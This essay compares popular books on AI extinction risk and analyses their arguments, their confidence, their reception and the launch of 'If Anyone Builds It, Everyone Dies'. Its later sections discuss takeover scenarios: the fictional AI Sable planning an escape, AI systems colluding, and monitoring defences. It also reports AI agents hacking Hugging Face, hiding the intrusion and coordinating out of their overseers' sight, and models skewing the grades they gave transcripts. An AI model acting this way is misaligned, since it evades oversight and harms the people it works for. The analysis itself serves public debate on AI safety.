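Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant, a human team supplying constant effort raises the machine's intelligence by the same amount each year. If the machine does the research itself instead, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, each gain makes the next one larger and growth becomes exponential. Bostrom keeps the fraction, optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, in the main text and puts the calculus in a box.

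The arrangement works well because a reader who skips the box can still see the most important assumption, that more effort produces more progress. Brundage reports that the researcher Katja Grace questioned this assumption. She used funding as a rough measure of effort and found surprisingly little evidence that it strongly affects how fast a technology improves.

Russell puts introductions to search, logic, probability and machine learning in four appendices to *Human Compatible*. Ord goes further in *The Precipice*, where appendices and notes take up roughly half the printed pages. One appendix covers population ethics, the branch of philosophy about the value of creating new people. Most readers will be glad to skip it, but a donor who reads only the main chapters could underestimate how much philosophers disagree about this.

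Yudkowsky and Soares relied mostly on cutting. As yomoyomo points out, Yudkowsky's best-known earlier work for a wide audience, a Harry Potter story that teaches methods of reasoning, is longer than *War and Peace*. Soares joked to *The New York Times* that Yudkowsky wrote 300% of their book and he himself wrote minus 200%.

McKee thinks they cut too much. He would have added 15–20%, which he says would still have kept the book under 300 pages, or shortened the takeover story to make room for an explanation of how the proposed policies would work. He strongly disagreed that a book 20% longer would have 20% fewer readers, and said the extra length would hardly matter.

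Suppose the longer book does lose 20% of its readers, but its extra pages raise the share of readers it convinces by five percentage points. If the short version convinces a share *p* of its readers, the long one convinces 0.8 × (*p* + 0.05) of that same number. The longer book therefore convinces more people only if *p* is below 20%. If McKee is right that readers don't drop away, any gain in persuasion is worth having. Nobody has measured the loss of readers or the gain in persuasion, and McKee, who is selling a rival book, accepts that a proper test would be impossible.

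### Which objections to answer

Russell devotes a chapter of *Human Compatible* to objections. He sorts the people who raise them into those who deny that there is a problem, those who change the subject, and those who propose an easy fix, such as switching the machine off. To those who say it is too soon to worry, he replies that nobody would say that about a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years.

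People new to the subject do ask about the off switch. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video of a conversation with Yudkowsky, Soares and others. According to yomoyomo, one of the senator's staff asked why people couldn't just turn the AI off before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence would be an intelligent opponent and notice if people moved to cut the power.

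*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no equivalent of Russell's chapter, but its fifth chapter responds to several hopes about why a superintelligence might spare humanity. People might be useful to it or trade with it, it might keep a modified version of them or treat them as pets, or it might not care enough to kill them. Collier thinks some of the replies are good, but she complains that people had raised all of these objections by 2008, while specialists now argue mainly about other things, such as how suddenly AI will overtake people.

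The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* similarly breaks the case down into three claims that the authors defend at length and two assumptions that they rely on throughout but barely defend. The three claims are that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that its goals would almost surely lead it to do so, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail.

An objection's age is a poor reason to leave it out of a book for newcomers, who will be thinking of it for the first time. Leaving out specialists' objections causes problems later, because a minister convinced by the book may ask a scientific adviser about it and hear a serious counterargument that the book didn't prepare them for.

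### What to move online

Yudkowsky and Soares keep many of their further answers on a website, in a long list of questions and replies. Readers can submit their own questions.

Their proposal for AI chips is an example of this division. They want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier reports that more mainstream safety organisations think such policies would be impossible to carry out and would ruin the global economy. In the online material, the authors explain that a leading chip cost about $30,000 in mid-2025 and needs the cooling and power of a data centre. Eight would cost about $240,000, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. They would also allow some medical AI, with oversight. These details make the limit of eight seem much less strange, though they don't answer every economic worry.

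McKee thinks relying on the website is a mistake, because most people won't take in the material that way. It is also reasonable to guess the opposite, since the website is free and many people who buy a book never finish it.

Authors can also revise an online page after publishing it. With a printed book, as the essayist Gwern describes, they can't take back or adjust what they wrote. In a passage he marks as a later addition to his page on whether to talk about extinction, Soares says that plain speaking seems to have worked better and better since he and Yudkowsky drafted the original paragraph. Unmarked revisions make it hard to check later what an author had predicted.

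### How *Superintelligence* has aged

Bostrom published his book in 2014, several years before the first large language models. His explanations that don't depend on how engineers build an AI have lasted best.

| What Bostrom discussed in 2014 | How well it fits today's language models |
|---|---|
| High intelligence can go with almost any goal | Still relevant, as a claim about which minds are possible |
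| Very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims | Still relevant, though disputed as a prediction |
| Programmers might work out human values and write them into the code | Poorly, since developers mostly shape behaviour through training |
| A machine might do what people asked for and not what they meant | Partly, since models usually grasp the meaning but training can still reward the wrong thing |
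| An "oracle" might only answer questions | Partly, since chatbots began this way and developers then gave them tools for acting |
| Superintelligence might come from brain emulation, genetic enhancement or brain implants | Poorly as a guide to recent progress, which has come from machine learning |

The glossary's term for writing values into the code is "direct specification". Bostrom thought it unpromising for complicated human values and considered ways for a machine to learn them instead, so this part of the book is less outdated than it looks. A bigger change is that a machine's goals are now less separate from its knowledge. In explaining the orthogonality thesis, Brundage wrote that designers control an AI's motivations and can mix and match them with its knowledge. Developers of language models don't have that freedom, because a model learns facts and human values from the same text.

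The expected timing has changed too. Brundage defended Bostrom against critics who pointed to the limits of existing AI by arguing that safety research was worth starting even if highly intelligent systems were decades away. By 2025 Soares was citing the heads of AI companies, who spoke of AI systems that would outperform human researchers within one to four years.

At least one prediction looks wrong. Yudkowsky expected AI to pass through the human range of intelligence in almost no time, because he thought the gap between a village idiot and Einstein was tiny compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom borrowed this idea of the scale from him. Collier observes that AI systems have spent plenty of time in the human range. Their slow passage weakens the expectation of a sudden jump, but the scale could still be right, because the distance above Einstein could still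 be enormous.

Objections to the book have also become dated. Brundage quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2015 suggestion that AI research might hit a wall of complexity, leaving computers about as clever as people but with quicker access to knowledge. Eight years later, Bengio was publicly warning about AI.

### Did Yudkowsky and Soares fail to update?

Collier's most serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares have not changed their conclusions although the technology has changed completely. Yudkowsky had worked out the main argument by about 2008. He doubted for years that neural networks would achieve much, and has since admitted he was wrong. The new book is largely about neural networks, yet it reaches the same conclusions. Collier suspects Yudkowsky and Soares of using facts about current systems when these help their case and relying on pure reasoning when they don't.

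Yudkowsky has changed a central belief before. In 2000, to build a superintelligence, he founded the forerunner of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where he and Soares work. According to yomoyomo, he realised in 2001 that such a machine would not automatically be friendly, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be very hard. Collier's complaint is about the years since 2003.

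Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He agrees that the core argument doesn't depend on any particular design, but defends discussing current systems because they are familiar to general readers and show both what tools developers have for aligning an AI and how little researchers understand about what goes on inside one. He also disputes Collier's account of the history. As he remembers it, the original problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a procedure for finding them.

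Yudkowsky used to stress near misses, such as a machine that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music or freedom. He told Harms that the book puts less weight on them because current methods are too crude to get that close. He now expects training to instil something that looks roughly right in familiar situations but in its most extreme form is far from what the makers hoped for. *IABIED: Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, also finds that the book's authors have moved from a theory built on a sudden leap to a much broader one.

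The authors' reasons have therefore changed more than Collier acknowledges, but their conclusion has stayed the same. Keeping the same conclusion isn't a fault in itself. If the danger never depended on how people build AI, the arrival of neural networks gave the authors no reason to become less worried and little reason to become more worried.

The two sides came closest to testing their disagreement when they argued about Sable, the AI in the book's extinction story. Harms says the authors deliberately wrote a machine that can't improve itself much until after it has taken over, to show that their argument doesn't depend on an explosive leap. Collier conceded in the comments that she had overstated their view. She still thinks the story needs a sharp break with earlier systems, because Sable becomes able to plan its escape during a single sixteen-hour run. Without such a break, she argues,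 as she did in her review, lessons from earlier models should help people contain Sable.

Harms answers that such lessons would be useful but not enough. He compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers can draw on decades of experience with spacecraft but still get only one attempt. The comparison shows that people can learn a lot beforehand and still have only one attempt, but not that the attempt would fail. Collier objects mainly to the authors' certainty that it would. She says she would accept a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of catastrophe.

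Harms also defends the omissions as good writing, saying that the authors keep the book short by spending little time on parts of their worldview they consider inessential. That defence works only if the speed of AI progress is inessential, which Collier denies.

### Where the authors agree and differ

Authors with very different views of the danger make some of the same choices. Bostrom, Russell, Ord and McKee all try to make their main argument clear to readers without technical training, and the first three put harder material where those readers can skip it. Bostrom and McKee also tell readers how uncertain they are. McKee chose an alarming cover for *Uncontrollable* but describes the text as more nuanced and cautious.

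The authors disagree about how much a reader will put up with. McKee would rather add pages than leave a policy unexplained, while Yudkowsky and Soares accepted gaps in exchange for a shorter book. None of them has good evidence about what works best. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, says he isn't very good at predicting how people who know little about AI will respond to it, and most of the other specialists who reviewed it have the same difficulty.

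They also disagree about what to ask of readers at the end. Yudkowsky and Soares ask them to help stop the development of superintelligence. McKee decided it was a better strategy to argue for something desirable, which he calls safe AI innovation, than to argue against AI. He acknowledges that strict enough safety requirements might slow development anyway.

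## How strongly authors state the danger

Much the same argument appears in several of these books, but with very different levels of confidence. Bostrom, Ord, Russell and Suleyman all treat advanced AI as a grave danger. Only Yudkowsky and Soares say it would kill everyone, and people who share their worry disagree about whether saying so helps.

### How certain each book sounds

Bostrom comes closest to a prediction in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on whether doom is the default outcome. He writes that we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is a plausible default. More readers probably remember his comparison, near the end of the book, of humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

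In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. People sometimes repeat this as the chance that AI will kill everyone, but existential catastrophe is not limited to extinction. He says the figure is the right order of magnitude but could be off by a factor of about three, so the risk could be as low as 3% or as high as 30%. The figure also allows for people responding as the danger grows, and he would have made it substantially higher if he had assumed they would carry on as they are.

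Ord starts from the view, common among experts when he wrote, that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. If a catastrophe requires such systems, his overall estimate of one in ten implies a one in five chance of disaster once somebody builds them (0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2). The one in five figure is comparable to the claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because both are conditional on such systems being built. If Ord replaced his one in five with 99%, his overall estimate would rise to about one in two.

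Russell limits his strongest claim to machines with fixed objectives. Readers can accept his warning and still finish *Human Compatible* hopeful, although that hope depends on whether the alternative he proposes would work. Suleyman calls an early chapter of *The Coming Wave* "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". He is sure that the technology will spread but much less sure what will follow, and he worries about human misuse and surveillance states as well as runaway machines.

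Yudkowsky and Soares leave "probably" out of their title, although in the text they limit the claim to AI built with anything like current techniques. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, quotes their statement that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built such an AI yet. Outside the book, according to a review in Arc, Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares above 95%. These figures are bleaker than the title, since they leave little chance that people will decide not to build it.

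### The case for bluntness

Soares published MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) a few months before the book came out. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if someone mentions extinction with embarrassment, they conclude that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iranians learn to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

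He also thinks people become suspicious when a request is too small for the danger used to justify it. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that, in his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares noticed that national politicians were discussing AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a favour to big companies. This didn't surprise him, because he thought people who expected everyone to die would ask for much more than annual reports.

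A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that it was slightly too controversial and might have passed if the drafters had watered it down further. Soares concedes the evidence fitted both views.

Soares uses "courage" to describe what people say, not how rudely they say it. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he objected to the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake, which resembles Bostrom's calculation about tiny reductions in risk. Soares said that almost nobody who has studied the subject thinks the chance is tiny, and that retreating to this argument does a lot of damage. One commenter said the argument fails with the public because people hear such appeals regularly and have learned to ignore them. Others named exceptions to Soares's claim about people who have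 studied the subject, including Quintin Pope, the critic of the evolution comparison. One of them remembered Pope's estimate as around 1%.

The endorsements are Soares's main evidence that bluntness works. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains that its writer had expected few people to endorse a book with such a blunt title, even among those who found the threat credible. A blurb is therefore more informative here than on most books, because a retired general who praises this one risks looking foolish. Soares reports that his team approached about seven national security professionals and that five gave strong praise. His friend from SB 1047 admitted being somewhat surprised, but added that success in 2025 does not show that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

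The blurbs are milder than the title, though Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear adviser in the Obama White House, says that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to human annihilation. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, writes only of risks that advanced AI "could pose". Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official, tells readers they needn't agree with the predictions. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, says he is sceptical that current AI development will lead to extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls the risks "very real", though he wrote in 2023 that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction.

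The book's stark title evidently didn't deter these people, but most of them said the subject was important without endorsing the authors' certainty. MIRI also chose whom to ask, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public.

### The case for moderation

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander describes the other camp, the moderates. He belongs to it and puts the chance of doom below 25%. Moderates typically give AI a 5, 15 or 30% chance of turning against humanity. They want to keep companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay in the race, and study how AI systems form goals. They expect to understand the threat better later, when more of the public may support strong action. Until then, they think a cautious message keeps academia, industry and government willing to listen.

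MIRI compares this to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. It doesn't expect a warning clear enough to make waiting safe, and it thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases. Alexander notes that each camp honestly believes its position and also happens to think it makes better publicity. Outsiders have reason to be wary of both claims about publicity. Message tests can check them better than either camp's intuition can.

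Moderates can also point to past alarms. Alexander observes that people constantly hear of dangers that would change everything if they were real, such as falling sperm counts or dying bees, and dismiss most of them. They are often right to do so. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the predicted disaster never came. But the same habit led people to dismiss Covid while it was still confined to China. Alexander suggests that authors might make a convincing case by explaining why AI deserves an exception, instead of going over the difficulty of alignment again.

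Bluntness doesn't provide that explanation, because many people whose predictions failed were blunt too. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Malthus on population, the Y2K bug and Yudkowsky's earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. He adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve Yudkowsky.

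Yudkowsky and Soares have a chapter on why people ignore real dangers, with examples including Chernobyl and the *Titanic*. Ethics Unwrapped declines to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone but agrees with much of this chapter. AI developers can get rich or famous by continuing their work, they tend to be optimistic, and they find it easier to imagine losing to a competitor than to a machine. These biases would explain why people miss a true warning, but they are not evidence that this warning is true, since people could have had the same biases about Malthus's warning, which was wrong.

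Some of the dispute comes from treating frankness and certainty as the same thing. A commenter under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* rejected the claim in the book's title but agreed with Soares about how to speak. Someone can still say with full confidence that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. Another commenter warned that listeners feel stupid when a speaker treats a disputed belief as obvious. Soares accepted this and said he wasn't asking anyone to pretend something was obvious if they didn't think it was. By that standard, an author who puts the chance at one in five should say so, rather than claim certainty or switch to a safer topic such as terrorism.

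### Three questions the strong claim has to answer

An author who says everyone will die needs a much stronger argument than one who says the chance is one in five. Kraus, writing for the national security site Lawfare, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled.

The first is how hard alignment is. The authors compare it to building space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch; to running nuclear reactors, where a reaction can outpace the operators; and to computer security, where an attacker looks for the rarest flaw. Kraus answers that such comparisons can mislead. In their online supplement, the authors admit that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but point out that nuclear weapons don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while the forerunners of superintelligence have mostly been fairly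 harmless chatbots.

His main reason for hope is that AI systems could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to find a solution would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. The second claim seems too strong, because people often check work they couldn't have produced, such as a long mathematical proof. Checking is harder here, though, because there is no agreed test for whether a superintelligence is aligned, and a wrong answer could be fatal.

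Kraus next asks whether a misaligned AI would win. He treats the obstacles Sable overcomes in the authors' story as a list of possible defences. A company could stop when its AI began thinking in a language nobody could read, guard its models better, or use cheap language models to read the messages and memory of more capable ones. Other AI systems might also oppose a takeover. The authors reply that humanity wouldn't know how to keep those systems on its side and that they might collude with one another. Kraus thinks alignment needn't be perfect to prevent that, so whether a misaligned AI would win depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be.

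The third question is what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. Kraus finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects an AI of the cyberattacks or the plague, and that governments have no meaningful rules in place. The authors reply that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. They also doubt that lessons from weaker systems would carry over to one strong enough to kill everyone. Like Collier, Kraus complains that they don't make clear why.

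Events in 2026 gave both sides some support. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face and then tried to cover it up, coordinating on message boards they had set up without permission. The incident makes it harder to describe the forerunners of superintelligence as harmless chatbots or to dismiss collusion between AI systems. But people did identify AI agents as the culprits, and outside researchers published a detailed report, so the world got the kind of visible warning that is missing from Sable's story. Ajeya Cotra, one of those researchers, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and she wasn't sure the next warning would be as clear.

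The title's claim requires near-certainty at every step of the argument. If a reader gives a 90% chance that alignment fails, a 90% chance that the misaligned AI then wins, and a 90% chance that nothing people do beforehand prevents this, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. To reach 99%, the reader would need about 99.7% at every step. Yudkowsky has long distrusted such calculations because people set the later numbers too low, failing to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, and overlook other routes to the same result. His warning that the answer may be falsely reassuring is fair, but it doesn't justify putting every step at 99.7%.

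Alexander thinks that even when the argument is split into steps, it is hard to assign them probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the worst outcome in the next decade. Kraus agrees that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### How reviewers received the book

Reviewers who already worried about AI tended to accept the book's warning but not its certainty. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes one of the most widely read newsletters on AI, would add "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees. He calls the book the best long explanation of why everyone would die. The blogger at Bayesian Investor describes its first part as essential reading for anyone who isn't at least mildly worried, but also cites Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist is usually right to call something possible and usually wrong to call something impossible. By that rule,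 the authors are probably right that AI could kill everyone, but probably wrong to rule out particular safety strategies.

Some reviewers for the general press were much harsher. Book Marks' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a collection of review extracts, includes one critic who likens the book to a Scientology manual and another who complains of "flat assertions and shaky analogies". The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) calls it third-rate science fiction mixed with poor technical and geopolitical analysis. Even the reviewer for the AI publication Transformer, who thinks the book should be a wake-up call, found it a chore to read. Bad style matters in a book meant to reach people who have never thought about the subject, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

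A review in the newsletter Changing Lanes objected more specifically that the authors never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer republished it, he added some evidence against his own objection. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models judged about 74% of them positively when told that a negative judgement would get the writer punished, but only 3% when told that a positive judgement would. They behaved as if they cared what happened to the writers, which supports the authors' claim that trained systems can act on preferences, although wanting to spare someone punishment is not an alien goal.

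### Do warnings of extinction advertise AI?

Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic* was headlined "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", according to Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. Becker argues that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity serve the same interests as those who expect it to solve every problem, because both make the technology seem enormously powerful. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* discusses his argument and cites a Super Bowl commercial that Amazon presumably thought would help sell Alexa+, in which the assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several imagined ways.

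Some critics go further and call the warnings a deliberate sales technique. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* said of OpenAI that "the paranoia is the marketing". In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna accept that some people who sign public warnings are sincere, but accuse others, including Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, of wanting investment for their companies or money for their research centres.

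The accusation of marketing came up again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that their warnings were not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who was staying, said the same. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* was wary of the timing, because Anthropic was planning to go public that autumn at a projected valuation of $2 trillion.

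According to yomoyomo's *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること* (2026), the prospectus for that sale warns that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He suspects that such warnings work as sales talk, but he also quotes the Japanese writer Masayuki Hatta, who points out that listing a risk in a prospectus can protect a company against later lawsuits. Hatta concludes that the warning doesn't prove Anthropic takes safety seriously. Because the warning could serve this legal purpose, it isn't proof of a sales pitch either.

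The charge fits the motives of company executives better than those of Yudkowsky and Soares, who work for a nonprofit, MIRI, and want governments to outlaw what those companies are building. An investor who believed them would expect either a ban or human extinction, so their warnings give investors little reason to buy shares in AI companies. MIRI does need donations, as Bender and Hanna suggest, but that gives it no reason to make AI companies look attractive.

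Becker's charge of useful idiocy is harder to dismiss, because a sincere warning can still help the industry. Someone might finish the book convinced that superintelligence is possible and decide that a responsible company had better build it first. Critics usually point out that AI companies issued dire warnings and then raised huge sums. But those companies also had very popular products (Collier gives 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT in 2025), so we can't tell from the sums raised how much the warnings added.

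The danger can be real even if somebody profits from talking about it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* makes the better complaint that journalists treat people in the industry as the natural experts on its dangers. When Geoffrey Hinton told a BBC interviewer that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", the interviewer only said "Wow". She could have asked him how anyone arrives at such a number.

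Other critics worry that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, and also about who gets the blame. yomoyomo quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who says that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not why the bridge decided to fall. Her comparison is a good answer to a company that says its model went rogue, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, who also hold the builders responsible and want to stop them from building.

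## How a book gets into the hands of influential readers

Busy officials and executives usually hear of a book from a colleague, an interview or a newspaper rather than finding it in a shop, and authors and publishers work for months to get those mentions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had the best documented launch of the major books, because MIRI published accounts of it from the announcement in May 2025 to the first anniversary in September 2026. MIRI also ran much of the launch and has used it to raise money, so its dates and rankings are more reliable than its impressions of how well the launch went.

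### Why wait for a publisher?

Yudkowsky and Soares could have posted their text online as soon as it was ready. In the comments under Soares's announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, one reader asked why people who believed the threat was imminent would hold the book back for four months. A MIRI employee replied that the wait was a real drawback, but that MIRI expected a much smaller audience if it self-published. MIRI wanted to reach people beyond those who would hear about the book from a friend on LessWrong, the forum where the announcement appeared. A more typical publishing schedule would have taken another 3 to 20 months.

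A trade publisher provides editing, access to bookshops and media contacts. Gil Duran's first book, about the politics of Silicon Valley billionaires, is a good example from outside AI risk. In *The Nerd Reich is a New York Times Instant Bestseller*, Duran (2026) thanks an agent who took him on when no other would answer his queries, an editor who coached him, and a team that got him onto major programmes. MIRI had a publicist as well as its publisher, Little, Brown.

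The authors give up some control in return. Several commenters disliked the cover, and one at first thought the book was self-published, an impression a well-known publisher is supposed to prevent. The drafts also went through focus groups made up mainly of people who knew nothing about the subject. A commenter worried that this left out informed sceptics. The reply was that the team had spent plenty of time arguing with sceptics, but that this material would go online.

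### Advance copies and blurbs

Publishers send out advance copies so that endorsements and reviews are ready when the book appears. MIRI's *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* (2025) included praise from the actor Stephen Fry and the writer Tim Urban four months before the book went on sale. MIRI had few advance copies to send and asked its followers for introductions to public figures, policy analysts and policymakers who ought to see one.

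An advance copy is the most direct way to reach a particular official, but the public learns of it only if the official agrees to be quoted. *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a page on the book's website, has 23 blurbs: eight under science and academia, five under national security and ten under other endorsements. At least seven of the 23 were predictable, since by MIRI's own account they came from people who had already spoken publicly about their worries, such as Max Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*.

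MIRI mentions loose connections to the geneticist George Church and to Bruce Schneier, but its writer had never expected a blurb from Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. His endorsement can reassure readers outside AI circles, but it is weak evidence that the argument is right, since he is an economist. The security officials who endorsed the book know how governments misjudge threats, but most of them have no special knowledge of how AI systems work. Yoshua Bengio, who does have that knowledge, calls the book "a thought-provoking scenario" in his blurb without adopting its conclusion.

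Blurbs are also edited. One by R.P. Eddy, a former White House security official, exists in two versions with different opening sentences. Fry's original ends with a swear word, while the version in the Portobello Bookshop's listing for the British paperback ends with "we must wake up". The same supporter can appear more than once in the publicity. Scott Alexander supplied a blurb and then reviewed the book on Astral Codex Ten while it was still on preorder.

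### Preorders and bulk orders

Preorders help publishers and shops estimate how many copies they will need, and they count towards the first week's sales, as MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* explained to supporters. A book that runs out of stock at launch loses buyers just when most people are hearing about it. Retailers had already run out of paperbacks of *Obsolete*, another book about the AI industry, when its author announced the launch in 2026 in a newsletter of the same name.

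MIRI worked hard to get preorders. At the LessOnline conference, Soares held a question session only for people who had ordered the book, and MIRI planned more such events. Some supporters had reasons to preorder besides wanting to read the book. One commenter under the announcement looked forward to reading it but also described preordering as a very cheap way to gain some influence over the future. Another hoped that an order from a German bookshop would make a difference.

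A bestseller list is meant to show what many separate customers chose, and a single organisation could distort it by buying thousands of copies of a book. *The New York Times* therefore counts bulk purchases only at its discretion, and prints a dagger beside titles whose sales include them. An order for more than about fifty copies may add nothing to a book's ranking, or even count against it. MIRI told supporters that buying five or ten copies for friends and family was generally fine, but discouraged buying copies just to inflate the numbers, since these would be thrown away or go unread.

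This rule catches one buyer who orders a thousand copies, but not two hundred supporters who buy five each because a nonprofit asked them to. MIRI made its request openly, and such requests are ordinary. Duran also thanks the people who preordered his book or bought it in its first week, when it reached third place. Still, a high place on the list can reflect how well a group organises its existing supporters. In March 2026 MIRI told its supporters that without their help the book might never have made the list. It then asked them to buy tickets for the opening weekend of *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, for much the same reason.

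### What a place on the list measures

*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reports that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth on the hardcover nonfiction list. But it was not among the ten bestselling nonfiction hardcovers that Publishers Weekly (2025) listed for the launch week, which ended on 20 September.

The two results are compatible because the lists cover different books. *The New York Times* ranks advice, cookery and self-help separately, while five of the ten titles in Publishers Weekly fell into those categories. In the week that ended on 6 September, for example, Christine Brown Woolley's memoir *Sister Wife* came first in *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) but fourth in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), behind three books, including a self-help book by Mel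 Robbins. A book in eighth place on the first list could easily fall just outside the top ten on the second.

MIRI's reports on the launch don't include the number of copies sold, so any figure for the first week is an estimate. In the week after the launch, the book in 25th place sold 3,694 hardcovers, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). If *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ranked between tenth and 25th in its first week, it probably sold several thousand copies. The top title in the week ending 6 September sold 30,871.

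The first week also differs from every later one because it includes preorders. The book came out on a Tuesday, so its launch week had only five days of ordinary sales but four months of preorders. A book with 5,000 preorders and no later sales could reach the top 25 for a week, while one that sells 1,000 copies every week for a year might never appear on a list, although it would sell 52,000.

None of these numbers shows whether anyone opened the book. One commenter asked what the ranking meant when the book had so few Amazon reviews. The question was fair, though customers had had little time to finish the book and review it.

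A place on the bestseller list is still useful publicity. As another commenter understood it, bookshops give it some weight when they decide what to stock. Publishers can also advertise it long after the week it describes. The listing for the British paperback, due on 17 September 2026, puts "The Instant New York Times Bestseller" above all the blurbs. Narrower rankings deserve less attention because they are easier to win. *Obsolete* was the top new release in technology on Kindle, a category with far fewer competitors.

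### Reviews and interviews

Reviews and excerpts reach people who would never look for a book about AI, but an author can't control what they learn about the book, and a hostile review may put them off reading it. *The Atlantic* published both a long excerpt from the second chapter and Becker's attack on the book. *The New York Times* ran a profile of Yudkowsky by Kevin Roose, who also interviewed him for the podcast *Hard Fork*. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, the *Times* then printed a scathing review by Stephen Marche. *The Guardian* made the book its book of the day.

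The authors gave interviews to audiences that rarely overlap. They appeared on Ezra Klein's podcast, which many Democrats follow, and Soares went on *War Room*, the programme of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They also gave interviews to the science presenter Hank Green, Sam Harris and CNN. MIRI says that these appearances received millions of views. This total counts someone who watched three interviews as three views, and it may include people who left after a minute. It also measures attention to the authors rather than the book's readership, since a viewer can learn the phrase "grown, not crafted" from an interview and never buy the book.

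MIRI says the book has cost far more to produce and promote than it has brought in, and the authors had warned beforehand that they would probably never make any money from it. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025, similar to earlier years, and gives no separate figure for the book. At the end of the year it tried to raise $6 million, including $1.6 million that another fund would contribute if donors matched it. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured the matching money. Even if the $1.8 million doesn't include the matching money, the total was only about $3.4 million, so a bestseller and months of publicity did not bring in the donations MIRI had hoped for.

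An organisation that wants to change policy can reasonably lose money on a book. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on what else the money could have paid for, such as more meetings with officials, and nobody has measured how the options compare.

### Translations and free copies

Translations matter more for this book than for most, because Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement that would have to include China. By March 2026, six months after publication, the book was out in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian. Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions were scheduled for that spring, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin ones later in the year. When Soares announced the book, a commenter suggested spending $8,000 to start the Chinese translation before the English proofreading was finished. Translators who start early may have to redo passages that change, but a late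 translation can miss the period when journalists are interested.

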